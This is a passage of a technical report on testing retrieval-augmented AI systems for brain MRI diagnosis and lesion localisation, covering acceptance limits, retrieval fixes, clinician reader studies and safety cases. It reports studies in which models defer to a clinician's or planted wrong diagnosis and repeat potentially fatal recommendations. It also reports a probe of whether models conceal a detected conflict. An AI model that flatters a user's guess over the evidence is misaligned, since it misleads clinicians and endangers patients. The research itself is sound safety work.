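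Limits should be strictest for the most serious harm and apply to the upper end of the confidence interval, since the true rate may be higher than the observed one. The table applies illustrative limits to the 140 diagnoses that were initially correct. Its upper bounds are one-sided 95% bounds, so if the true rate were above the bound, there would be as few flips as were observed less than 5% of the time.

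| Possible harm | Limit | Harmful flips | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent harm or death | 1% | 3 (2.1%) | 5.4% | Fail |
| Temporary harm that needs treatment | 5% | 5 (3.6%) | 7.4% | Fail |
| No injury | 15% | 12 (8.6%) | 13.5% | Pass |

This test could not have passed the 1% limit, because 140 cases give an upper bound of 2.1% even with no severe flips. The team should check for this in advance and collect more cases or restrict the system's use, rather than relax the limit afterwards.

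Other targets can be impossible because the system gets too few cases right overall. Suppose a hospital wants a system to answer only the 10% of cases in which it is most confident, and to be right in at least half of those. If the system is right in only 4.6% of all cases, as the best of the small models was on the rarest diseases, even perfect confidence scores could not raise its accuracy on those it answers above 46%. Jiang and colleagues recommend making this check before trying to improve the confidence scores.

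The limits can come from the hazard log. Suppose the hospital sees 100 relevant patients a year and will accept at most one severe injury in ten years, and clinicians are likely to stop half of the severe errors. Severe harmful flips must affect no more than 2 patients in 1,000. Showing this by testing alone would take about 1,500 patients with no severe flips, so a hospital with a smaller test set would also need controls that stop errors from reaching patients.

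Each task and each group of patients needs its own limit. For localisation, the team might require that the interval for the net change exclude a loss of more than five points. The example clearly fails this requirement because its interval runs from a loss of 25 points to a loss of 11. The extra correct diagnoses do not compensate for that failure.

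## Reducing the shift and checking the fix

A system that fails its acceptance limits may pass after developers change it, which they can do at any step from the query to the final answer. Most published tests of such fixes scored only written answers, so they do not show how the fixes affect lesion boxes. A fix that improves diagnosis may leave a misplaced box unchanged or make it worse.

### What ordinary retrieval loses

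The most detailed evidence on where retrieval goes wrong comes from a Yale-led study by Kim, Sohn and colleagues, first posted in 2025 and revised in 2026. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered 100 questions from real patients and 100 exam-style cases, each with and without retrieval. In the conventional set-up, the system searched with the question as written and gave the model the 16 top-ranked passages. Eighteen medical students, residents and fellows made 80,482 judgements about the passages, citations and answers.

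Only 21.8% of the passages contained a fact that the answer needed, and for 31% of questions, none of the 16 passages did. Fewer than half of the passages the models cited were relevant. When a search about whether poison ivy is contagious returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, Llama used them in its answer.

With retrieval, the share of answers that contained no false statement fell from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. For GPT-4o, that means 12 more answers out of 200 contained a false statement. If the two sets of answers were independent, the margin of error would be about nine points, and chance could explain the fall. The margin is probably narrower because both sets of answers were to the same questions. The reviewers also agreed only moderately on what counted as false. The result is better evidence that retrieval failed to help than that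 it did harm.

### Better queries

Kim, Sohn and colleagues had the model answer first without retrieval, then searched with its reasoning and answer instead of the original question. This can add clinical terms that the question lacks, but it makes the search depend on the model's first guess, as in the case of the child with ehrlichiosis, where the search returned only evidence about parvovirus. The model also has to generate one extra answer per case.

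A safer query for the corpus callosum case would list findings, such as a single large mass with an open ring, and leave out the suspected disease. Even then, the wording of the query can change what is retrieved. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes two queries about the same pregnant patient. The one that mentioned "severe nausea" retrieved a section on treatment, and the answer named specific drugs. The one that used the medical term, hyperemesis gravidarum, retrieved a definition and a student exercise, and the answer recommended only an unnamed drug for nausea.

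To test a new query method, a team can take the cases the model gets wrong without retrieval and count how often the search finds evidence for the true disease. If the method works only when the first guess is right, this count will be low. The team should also enter each case in several wordings.

### Filtering passages

A filter removes unhelpful passages before the model reads them. Kim, Sohn and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 3,200 of the experts' relevance judgements, then had it accept or reject each of the top 256 passages. If it rejected them all, the main model answered without any. The filter's F1 score was 0.62, compared with 0.52 for the same model without this training and 0.44 for GPT-4o.

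The table shows the effect of the new queries and the filter together on 2,374 medical exam questions.

| Model | No retrieval | Conventional retrieval | New queries and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | 56.0% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0% | 66.7% | 68.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | 69.9% | 73.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4% | 70.3% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | 70.7% | 73.3% |
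| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 75.8% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | 76.2% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | 79.9% | 81.5% |

All nine models did better with the fixes than with conventional retrieval. The two strongest still did slightly better without any retrieval, although the one-point difference for GPT-5.4 is within the margin of error. On 1,278 published clinical cases, conventional retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's score by five points, and the fixes recovered four of them.

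Most of the gain came from the new queries. For Llama-3.1-70B, they alone raised accuracy by 2.4 points over no retrieval, and adding the filter increased the gain to only 2.6. The filter requires up to 256 extra judgements per question, so a team should check that it improves accuracy enough to justify them.

Average results improved, but the most dangerous errors did not become less frequent. In the dermatologists' review of 40 patients, the system missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six patients under each of the three approaches. With so few patients, the true miss rate could be from about 6% to 30%, so the sample was too small to reveal a modest improvement.

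A relevance filter is also limited in how well it can correct a shift toward common patterns. An accurate abstract on ordinary multiple sclerosis is relevant to a lesion in the corpus callosum, so a good filter should keep it even though it may add to the shift. The simulated filters in the chest X-ray study avoided this problem only by using the patient's true findings. A team can test for it by counting typical and atypical reports before and after filtering. If the filter removes mostly case reports of unusual patients, it may increase the shift while raising average relevance.

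### Restricting sources

Developers can limit a search to sites that experts trust. *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, Epping and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 130 neurology questions from the group's earlier study. The researchers ran three models from Perplexity, an AI search company, first with the whole web and then with only the sites of the American Academy of Neurology and its journals. Neurologists marked the answers without knowing which setting had produced them.

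| Model | Correct with the whole web | Correct with guideline sites only |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60% | 78% |
| Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% |

The weakest model gained the most. When it cited at least one news site, blog or general health page, its odds of a better mark halved. However, as in the earlier study, the questions came from the guidelines being searched, which favoured the restriction. The study did not test the models without retrieval, and its questions included no images.

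The restriction could backfire for an atypical patient, because guidelines mostly describe the usual presentation. Kim, Sohn and colleagues found that searching only textbooks, guidelines and similar references reduced accuracy on the published clinical cases, while searching a broader collection improved it.

Retrieval can also return the wrong passage from a trusted source. Clinicians had validated the collection of sources used by the maternal-health assistant in *Offline-First Quantized AI*. In 74 matched pairs of answers, retrieval improved 11, made little difference to 52 and worsened four because of the content it returned. The other seven were also worse with retrieval, but for no clear reason.

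Someone has to maintain the list of permitted sources, and the system cannot find anything outside it. The test should therefore include patients whose disease or lesion site those sources do not cover.

### Balancing typical and atypical reports

A developer could set quotas, for example two reports of the usual presentation and two of unusual ones for each candidate disease. Nobody appears to have published a test of this. Quotas would stop seven abstracts on ordinary multiple sclerosis from crowding out the rest, but they could also make unusual lesion sites seem more common than they are. If one patient in 20 has a lesion at the unusual site and half the reports describe it, a model that counts reports will overestimate its frequency tenfold. A short summary for each disease, giving the number of patients with lesions at each site, would be more accurate but take more work to prepare.

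DeepLens, a text-only diagnosis system from the company John Snow Labs, hides the number of papers instead. Bayeshi, Kocaman and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* that it merges the selected abstracts into one note without disease names or citations, partly to prevent bias from paper counts. DeepLens also extracts the patient's findings from the case description before searching. When it compares diagnoses, a program deletes any argument that does not quote one of those findings exactly.

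DeepLens diagnosed 60% of 915 cases correctly, while the same model without the pipeline diagnosed 24%. The gain comes from all five stages together, so it does not show how much the note contributed. Each case took 24 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for a direct call to a large commercial model. A note without disease names could still mention that lesions usually lie beside the ventricles, and so shift the box the model draws around a lesion.

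A team can test quotas or merged notes by keeping the scan fixed and varying the share of abstracts that name each site. It should also check typical patients, because a balanced set of abstracts has failed if it prevents errors in atypical patients but causes as many in typical ones.

### Recording the image reading first

The program can require the model to describe the scan and draw a box before searching the literature. It then saves that box and lets the literature change only the diagnosis. In the MELAS case, this would have combined the correct diagnosis with the earlier, well-placed box.

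The GAZE averages suggest what this could achieve for other patients. Taking the Qwen model's boxes from the run with visual tools and its diagnoses from the run with search would give a localisation score of 42.1 and a Top-1 accuracy of 23.3%. Both are close to the model's best results for each task, and no single configuration achieved both.

Saving the box before the search would probably make Gemini 3 Flash less accurate at localisation. It scored 46.8 with visual tools alone and 58.2 when it could also search, so an early box might lower the score by about 11 points. In the example of 200 patients, an early box would prevent 46 harmful flips but also 10 helpful ones.

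The program itself has to keep the box, because showing the model an earlier marking may not protect it from misleading text. *When Prompts Mislead* (2026) tested a model on photographs of the retina. Accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.75 when researchers outlined the true lesion on the image, and to 0.85 when they added text that agreed with the outline. When the text disagreed, accuracy fell to 0.46, even though the outline was still there.

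This fix needs one extra model call. To check it, the team compares the saved boxes with boxes from a run without retrieval. If the saved boxes score worse, retrieved text may be reaching the model too early.

### A separate localisation model

A second model can draw the box from the scan alone. Retrieved text cannot move the box if the program never passes the literature or the suspected diagnosis to that model. The team can check this by switching the search on and off and confirming that the boxes are identical.

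The specialised system in *Enhancing Brain MRI Anomaly Detection and Reasoning with ROI Rethink* did better than a large general model on common brain diseases but worse on the unfamiliar diseases in NOVA, which its developers had kept out of training. A hospital could therefore remove the shift and still get inaccurate boxes for the rare diseases that prompted the search.

The second model also needs its own training scans with reference boxes, testing and updates. Sometimes its box will not fit the main model's diagnosis, and the developer must decide what to show the doctor. Showing the disagreement is safer than letting the main model resolve it without the doctor knowing.

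### Instructions to trust the image

Adding an instruction takes almost no effort, but it has worked poorly against conflicting text. In the study by Restrepo and colleagues, it barely changed the results. Jung and Wang told their model that the text contained "historical distractors" and to ignore any text that contradicted the X-ray, and the results got slightly worse. The test was somewhat unfair, because one of the five reports was the patient's own and the instruction described it wrongly. Correcting the model's attention directly worked much better in the same study.

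Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help in *When Prompts Mislead* either. The model tended to describe features that matched the false text instead of correcting itself.

Instructions may work better against a model's own expectations than against misleading retrieved text. Mayer and colleagues improved results by warning models about rare anatomy, but their test included no retrieved text that contradicted the image. A team should therefore test an instruction with text that names the wrong site, and test it separately on typical and atypical patients. The test should also include faint lesions, where a model that follows the instruction too strictly might ignore literature that ought to change its answer.

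### Declining to answer when text and image conflict

A system could stop and refer the case to a radiologist when the text and the image disagree, but only if something detects the disagreement. Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter (2026), in *Uncertainty, Not Concealment*, gave four small, older models chest X-rays with reports that did not match them. The models could answer that the image supported the report, contradicted it or was inconclusive. None reported a contradiction for any mismatched pair. One model, Qwen2-VL, answered "supports" at least 99% of the time.

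Eldagla and colleagues then tested whether the models had detected the conflict but failed to report it. A simple classifier using the models' internal activity distinguished matched from mismatched pairs only weakly (about 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). In the model they studied most closely, amplifying this signal produced no reports of contradiction. Removing the "inconclusive" option raised the rate of such reports to at most 3%, compared with 1.3% for matched pairs. They conclude that the models were uncertain, rather than failing to report a conflict they had detected, so pushing them for a definite answer is unlikely to help. The study did not check how well the models could read the X-rays, and current models may do better.

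A journal abstract about other patients does not strictly contradict this patient's scan, so a model that looks for contradictions could correctly find none and still move the box.

A program can instead compare the boxes from before and after the search and refer the case to a radiologist if their IoU falls below a limit such as 0.3. This does not depend on the model flagging a problem. It would have caught the MELAS error if the two boxes overlapped as little as their scores suggest. It would miss cases where both boxes are wrong in the same way and refer some patients whose box had improved. The team should report how many harmful changes the rule catches, how many correct answers it withholds and how many extra cases radiologists must read, because a rule that refers half of all patients may be unusable even if it is accurate.

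### Whether better retrieval and stronger models will be enough

Some evidence suggests that the problem will shrink as the technology improves. The fixes by Kim, Sohn and colleagues helped every model compared with conventional retrieval, and RADAR's curated source improved diagnosis for all five models tested. Search did little damage to Gemini 3 Flash, so Alim and colleagues suggest that stronger models can use literature without harming localisation. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro also largely ignored irrelevant history in tests by Restrepo and colleagues.

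But GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the text almost completely when it contradicted the X-ray. Alim and colleagues expect that even with better retrieval, models will still need to resolve conflicts between text and image.

Better retrieval may not improve written answers, as tests of MAM-AI show. MAM-AI is an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs on an Android device and searches 87 guideline documents. Ren replaced its embedding model and measured the effect on 312 cases written by Kenyan nurses. The share of useful passages among the top three rose from 27.0% to 39.6%, but the share of key facts in the answers rose only from 12.5% to 12.6%. Answers without retrieval contained 17.8% of the key facts. A better prompt roughly doubled the share of key facts, but it was still higher without retrieval (32.8%) than with it (27.9%).

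Ren attributes the result mainly to the small model's poor use of the passages, yet larger models lost more from retrieval on a separate set of health questions. The loss grew from 0.01 points for a 4-billion-parameter model to 0.10 for a 33-billion-parameter model, on a scale with a maximum of 1. An AI judge scored the answers, and the questions involved no images, but the pattern matches that found by Kim, Sohn and colleagues. A strong model has already learned much of what the search returns, so it gains less from a good passage and can still be misled by a bad one.

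The case that conflict will remain is stronger for the shift toward common patterns, because better retrieval removes irrelevant text, but relevant and accurate text can cause this shift. Stronger models might learn to weigh such text correctly, as the newest ones did with repeated reports when researchers supplied the correlations. The image-conflict tests used models from 2025 and reports presented as describing the patient, so they do not establish how a current model would treat abstracts.

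### When to switch retrieval off

It is better to switch retrieval off for a task when the system does at least as well without it, both overall and for atypical patients, and the task doesn't need information that the model lacks. Drawing a box around a visible lesion will often meet these conditions, because the scan shows where the lesion is and the literature describes other people. In GAZE, for example, search lowered the Qwen model's score by 17.6 points. But the published scores for Gemini 3 Flash with visual tools were better with search on, so a hospital has to measure its own system.

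People who used LouiS inferred the site of a stroke from its signs more accurately, and switching off its search would remove that benefit. Retrieval also remains useful for diagnosing rare diseases, and it is necessary for recent guidelines, local protocols and patients' records. A very strong model may answer questions about well-established medical knowledge better without retrieval. The hospital would then lose the citations, but these are less useful than they seem. Even with the fixes by Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 36.3% of the passages cited in a sample of published cases were irrelevant.

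Switching retrieval off only for the patients it would harm would be better still, but Ren found no reliable way to identify them. In a test of 300 questions with one small model, the search's similarity score was no better than chance at predicting whether retrieval would help. A perfect rule for when to retrieve would have raised the share of key facts from 29.7% to 35.4%. Until someone finds a usable signal, whether to retrieve has to be decided by task.

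To switch off retrieval for localisation, the developer must keep the retrieved text out of the model's input for that task. If one call produces both the diagnosis and the box around the lesion, the abstracts remain in the input even when the prompt tells the model to ignore them while drawing the box. The developer therefore needs separate calls, and should check the logs to confirm that the localisation call contains the scan and no literature.

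### Retesting diagnosis and localisation together

Every fix needs a new test of diagnosis and localisation on the same patients, because the visual tools that restored the Qwen model's boxes also removed most of its diagnostic gain from search. The comparison must also include the model without retrieval.

| | No retrieval | Original retrieval | Retrieval with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 140 | 148 | 146 |
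| Right location | 120 | 84 | 106 |

With the filter, the system gets 22 more locations right than with the original retrieval and only two fewer diagnoses, but it still gets 14 fewer locations right than with no retrieval. If that net loss comes from 20 harmful flips and 6 helpful ones, McNemar's statistic is 14²/26 = 7.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 95% interval for the loss runs from about 2 to 12 points, so the filter doesn't meet the requirement to exclude a loss of more than five points. The team could keep the filter for diagnosis and switch retrieval off for localisation, then test that combination as a new system.

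A team that tries many fixes on the same patients may also choose one that appears to work only by chance. If it tests eight useless fixes at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one will appear to make a difference is about one in three (1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34). The team should choose a fix using one set of patients and confirm it on cases it has withheld. Kim, Sohn and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison with no retrieval whenever the model, the search method, the document collection or the intended use changes.

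## Testing whether clinicians catch the errors

The hazard log's estimate of one injury a year from misplaced boxes assumes that a radiologist compares each box with the scan and misses one wrong box in five. Safety arguments for clinical AI often rely on this kind of check. Reader studies, in which clinicians judge cases with and without help from a system, suggest that the share of errors clinicians miss depends on their experience and perhaps on the evidence shown beside the system's answer.

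### Why a shifted answer passes a check

Doctors who doubt an AI answer can open the papers it cites and see whether they are relevant. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a test in which models had to cite a PubMed paper from memory for every claim. Claude Opus 4.6 cited 577 different papers, of which 78.9% came from unrelated fields. A doctor could notice the mismatch by reading the abstracts, but would be reassured if they checked only that the papers existed.

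When retrieved papers have misled the AI system, the doctor has to look at the scan again to catch the error. Reading the papers won't reveal it, because they support the wrong answer and only the scan conflicts with it.

A correct diagnosis, as in the MELAS case, may make a wrong lesion location even harder to notice, because it gives the doctor a good reason to trust the system. This is an inference, as nobody appears to have measured how much a correct diagnosis increases trust in the location shown with it.

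### Reader studies in brain MRI

The brain MRI study that comes closest to testing a retrieval system is *Human-AI collaboration in large language model-assisted brain MRI differential diagnosis* (Kim, Wihl and colleagues, 2025). It tested Perplexity, a search engine that cites web pages, running GPT-4. Six radiology residents with about six months' experience of brain MRI each worked through 40 difficult cases, using Perplexity for half and ordinary internet search for the other half. Their three suggested diagnoses included the right one in 61.4% of cases with Perplexity and 46.5% with ordinary search.

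When Perplexity did not mention the right diagnosis, the residents found it themselves in only 10 of 40 cases. When Perplexity did mention the right diagnosis, they still left it out of their answer in 13 of 73 cases. Perplexity's responses cited 13 sources on average, too many to check one by one. The residents did not record a diagnosis before searching, so the study could not measure how many correct answers they abandoned.

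*The Expertise Paradox*, a study by Schramm and colleagues later published in *Radiology* (May 2026), also found a larger gain for less experienced readers. Twelve readers described 40 brain MRI scans and gave up to three diagnoses for each. GPT-4.1 then suggested diagnoses based on each reader's description, and the reader could revise their diagnoses. The table uses the published figures reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much*. The table's last column covers GPT-4.1 and two other models working from the same descriptions.

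| Readers (four in each group) | Right diagnosis in top three, alone | With GPT-4.1 | Models without the reader's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurology and neurosurgery residents | 43.2% | 62.6% | 63.2% to 67.1% |
| Radiology residents | 59.6% | 74.4% | 71.8% to 77.6% |
| Neuroradiologists | 83.1% | 87.5% | 78.8% to 83.8% |

Both groups of residents were about as accurate as the models. If they had caught many of GPT-4.1's errors and accepted its correct suggestions, they should have been more accurate than the models. Only the neuroradiologists were, and their gain of 4.4 points could be due to chance (p = 0.086). Across all groups, more answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong, and readers rejected a correct suggestion more often than they gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong one.

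Experience made less difference in a study of brain tumours, *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists' Diagnostic Performance*. According to the medical news site ReachMD, top-three accuracy rose from 62.5% to 81.1% for trainees and from 80.7% to 90.2% for board-certified radiologists. Both groups saw one image slice per patient and answered the same cases twice, so seeing the cases a second time may explain some of the gain.

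In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, six radiologists worked from 500 written brain MRI reports. They were more accurate with suggestions from the model DeepSeek-R1, and their average time per report fell from 61 to 53 seconds. Junior radiologists benefited most.

These studies scored only the diagnosis, so they provide little evidence on whether clinicians notice misplaced boxes. Kim, Wihl and colleagues marked each lesion with an arrow, so participants did not have to find it. The LouiS trial scored the site of a stroke, and five answers changed from right to wrong, but participants worked from written descriptions of clinical signs rather than images.

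### Citations and wrong advice

The most relevant evidence on citations comes from dermatology. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a retrieval system, with passages from guidelines and a textbook. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

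Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 736 answers, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. Those 23 are only 4.4% of the 521 answers that were right at first, but that rate includes the many questions CORA also got right. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%). The table divides the disagreements by whether the physician thought at least one citation supported CORA.

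| Situation | Good outcome | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | Physician adopts the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | Physician keeps the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The last row rests on only 48 decisions, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference. The difference doesn't prove that citations cause physicians to accept wrong advice. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those it had already persuaded may have been more willing to say that a passage supported it. Harder questions could also have led to both convincing passages and uncertain physicians. Chanda and colleagues did not randomise the quality of the citations or include a version without any, and they recommend an experiment that does both.

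Trusting a supportive citation was usually sensible. On 192 questions rated by three physicians, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians found a supportive citation and 65.8% when they did not. Those percentages imply that about 11 of CORA's roughly 24 wrong answers appeared to have support, so a doctor who checked only for a supportive citation would have missed nearly half of the errors. Citations are a weaker sign of accuracy in some other systems. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that they did not make the medical answers in Google's AI Overviews more accurate.

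CORA's errors should also be easier to catch than a shift toward common patterns, because its passages only seemed to support the wrong options, and a closer reading could have shown that they didn't.

#### Training and experience

A randomised trial shows that wrong advice can mislead physicians even when it has no citations. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

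The physicians who received the planted errors scored 14 points lower for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). If the errors did not affect their scores on the three unaltered cases, their scores on the other three were about 28 points lower. Training did not prevent the harm. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Every physician had access to ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

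More experienced clinicians seem less likely to accept an AI's errors. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study by Song and colleagues in which ten readers assessed 100 chest imaging cases. Readers had higher odds of accepting a wrong suggestion when its explanation was of higher quality (odds ratio 1.71) and lower odds when they had more expertise (0.54). Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports an experiment in which physicians' accuracy held steady when an AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation, but medical students deferred to the wrong advice more often.

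These results are hard to reconcile with the trial in Pakistan, though differences in the doctors and the cases may explain the discrepancy. The kind of experience a clinician has probably affects the shift. A neuroradiologist should notice a box that misses a three-centimetre mass, regardless of the cited literature. But if the lesion is faint and the disease rare, the same neuroradiologist may depend on the literature to know where to look.

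### When the clinician steers the system

A clinician's check is less useful if the clinician has already influenced the answer. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this influence on 61 published hospital cases with 21 versions of eight models, varying how much reasoning each model did. They compared each model's answer from the case alone with its answer after reading a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps.

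When the clinician's list came from an expert, the share of answers that had at least three diagnoses in common with it rose from 65.8% to 93.5%, although the prompt told the model to do its own analysis. The share of answers containing the true diagnosis rose by 20.4 percentage points on average. Some of that gain came from repeating the expert list, which always contained the true diagnosis. When a clinician's list left out the true diagnosis, the share of answers containing it fell by 5.4 points. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

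The models also repeated misleading next steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of these in at least one of 20 runs. Keeping only the recommendations that appeared in more than half the runs cut the average rate across models from 32.1% to 5.3%. In the three models that Lopez and colleagues tried, adding a statement that the clinician was unsure recovered most or all of the loss from misleading lists without removing the benefit of expert ones.

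Models seem to be influenced by a clinician's authority as well as by what the clinician says. *ROUNDS* (2026) gave seven models all the clinical evidence and then a wrong diagnosis. On a private set of dermatology cases, where the effect was largest, average accuracy was 61.0% when the wrong diagnosis came from a lay person and 34.1% when it came from a clinician.

#### How a search can return the doctor's own guess

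Literature search could make this influence circular. Suppose a doctor suspects multiple sclerosis and mentions it to the system. The system includes the suspicion in its search query, retrieves papers on multiple sclerosis, and gives that diagnosis with the papers as references. The diagnosis and the papers then look like two independent confirmations, although both stem from the doctor's guess.

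Some of the evidence for this loop comes from patients' searches. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, argue that an answer can be accurate, cite real sources and still mislead, because the system interprets the question too literally and takes facts out of context. They asked Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity why each of 28 medical procedures was safe, and then why it was dangerous. Of all the sources cited in either answer, an average of 16% appeared in both for Google and 31% for Perplexity. If each answer cited ten sources, the two answers would share about three for Google and five for Perplexity.

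Wong and colleagues also searched for 13 disputed diagnoses. Both services always mentioned the dispute when the query was just the name of the condition. When the query asked for its symptoms, Google mentioned the dispute 56% of the time and Perplexity 69%. The study used questions that patients might ask, but did not measure what patients concluded from the answers. The argument applies less strongly to neurologists than to patients, because a specialist would often know what was missing.

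Nobody appears to have tested the whole loop with doctors and a literature search.

| Step | Closest evidence | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor's guess shapes the query and the results | Opposite assumptions in patients' questions brought back different sources. In brain MRI, the word "juxtacortical" (next to the cortex) drew suggestions of multiple sclerosis for a patient with a rare tumour | A doctor's suspected diagnosis has the same effect on a literature search |
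| The model's answer moves toward the guess | Lopez and colleagues and *ROUNDS* found this when models received a clinician's view | Retrieved papers make the movement larger |
| The doctor takes the answer as independent support | Physicians in the CORA study changed their answers more often when a citation seemed supportive | Doctors do not allow for the effect of their own guess on the results |

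Suppose a doctor thinks multiple sclerosis is 60% likely and lymphoma 40%. If the system will find supporting papers for whichever disease the doctor names, its agreement is not evidence, and the probability should stay at 60%. But a doctor who treats the system as an independent colleague who is right 80% of the time will multiply the odds of 1.5 by 4 and wrongly conclude that multiple sclerosis is 86% likely.

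### Designing a reader test

A hospital can measure how often its own clinicians catch the shift. The test proposed below uses outputs from the hospital's system on patients with a known diagnosis and lesion site. The system's real errors are better than invented ones, which may be easier to spot.

| Output | Diagnosis | Box | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | Right | On the lesion | Accept both |
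| Shifted site | Right | At the disease's usual site | Keep the diagnosis and move the box |
| Shifted diagnosis | The more common disease | On the lesion | Change the diagnosis and keep the box |
| Both shifted | The more common disease | At that disease's usual site | Change both |

Each reader first gives a diagnosis and marks the lesion without help, then sees the system's output and gives a final diagnosis and site. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study by Chen and colleagues in which radiologists marked suspicious areas once alone and once with AI. The test program randomly decides whether each output appears with its citations. Every reader sees outputs with and without citations, but never both for the same patient.

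The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs whose error the reader corrects. The team should calculate it separately for diagnosis and lesion site. It should also report how often readers reject correct outputs, because a reader who distrusts everything would catch every error. The team should also count how often readers change a right answer to a wrong one. Some of these changes may be unrelated to the AI's advice. In the CORA study, six of the 23 changes from right to wrong happened when CORA had given the right answer. The team could measure this background rate by having readers take a second look at a few cases without any AI output.

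Readers who give their own answer before seeing the output may be more alert than they would be in practice. If the hospital plans to show the output from the start, a second group should see it that way. A test with many wrong outputs could also overstate the detection rate in normal use, because readers who meet frequent errors may learn to look for them. Half the outputs were wrong for the group with planted errors in the Pakistani trial, compared with one in eight in the CORA study.

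The test must be larger when errors are rare. To have an 80% chance of showing that citations lower the detection rate from 80% to 60%, the team needs about 81 wrong outputs with citations and 81 without. If each reader sees 40 patients and eight of the outputs are wrong, that takes about 20 readers. The real number is somewhat higher, because decisions by the same reader, or about the same patient, tend to be similar.

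The result goes into the hazard log in place of the assumed figure. In the 200-patient example, the box moved off the lesion in 23% of patients, which gave an estimate of 2.3 injuries a year if radiologists missed 20% of the errors. If the reader test finds that they miss 50% when citations are present, the estimate becomes

100 × 0.23 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 5.75 a year.

### Comparing displays

The same test can compare ways of presenting the output, and a randomised study suggests that the choice matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with either no AI advice or one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4.

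| Advice | Gain in accuracy over no advice | Wrong first diagnoses that readers followed |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Five diagnoses, each with a short reason | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was right. Readers followed a wrong first suggestion far more often when the display listed alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete and discourages readers from thinking of anything else. The comparison is less reliable than you would expect from the number of radiologists, because GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format. Step-by-step reasoning also had no significant advantage on cases where GPT-4's answer was right in every format or wrong in every format. None of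 the displays included citations.

The most direct way to reveal the shift is to show the answer from before the search beside the final one. A doctor can then see that the box has moved and compare both positions with the scan. Alternatively, the system could show only the final answer, with a warning when the two differ. Either display could fail if doctors simply choose the later answer, or the one with references.

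Always returning to the earlier answer would not be safe either. In the 200-patient example, it would locate lesions more accurately overall but lose more correct diagnoses than it saved. The reader test should therefore score the choice doctors make after a warning and count how many warnings they dismiss.

Chanda and colleagues propose labels that show whether a source proves the answer or only concerns the same subject. The label for a lesion box could state that the paper describes other patients and give the number with lesions at each site. They also suggest an explicit check before a doctor changes an answer. For this error, the doctor could be required to mark the lesion on the scan before seeing the box.

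The software should hide that mark from the model until the model has answered. Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's independent view before entering a clinician's reasoning, at least for models that readily agree with the user. Recording both readings separately and then revealing them together gives the doctor their own opinion to defend and prevents the model from copying it.

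## Approving the system and monitoring it in use

Someone has to judge whether the test results show that a system is safe enough for a hospital to use. A safety case sets out the reasoning for that judgement. It states a claim about safety, gives the evidence for each step in the argument, and specifies in advance which results would be grounds for rejecting the claim.

### A safety case for a brain MRI system

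The safety case below is for the system in the 200-patient example, except that a separate call now draws the lesion box from the scan alone, so only the diagnosis uses the literature. We assume that a new test gives the same diagnostic results as before. The safety case covers only the risk that the search adds, whereas a full one would also cover the errors the model makes without the search.

The system is intended for use by neuroradiologists at one hospital, for adults with an abnormal brain MRI who do not need emergency treatment. The neuroradiologists record their own reading before using it, and the surgical planning software does not import the box.

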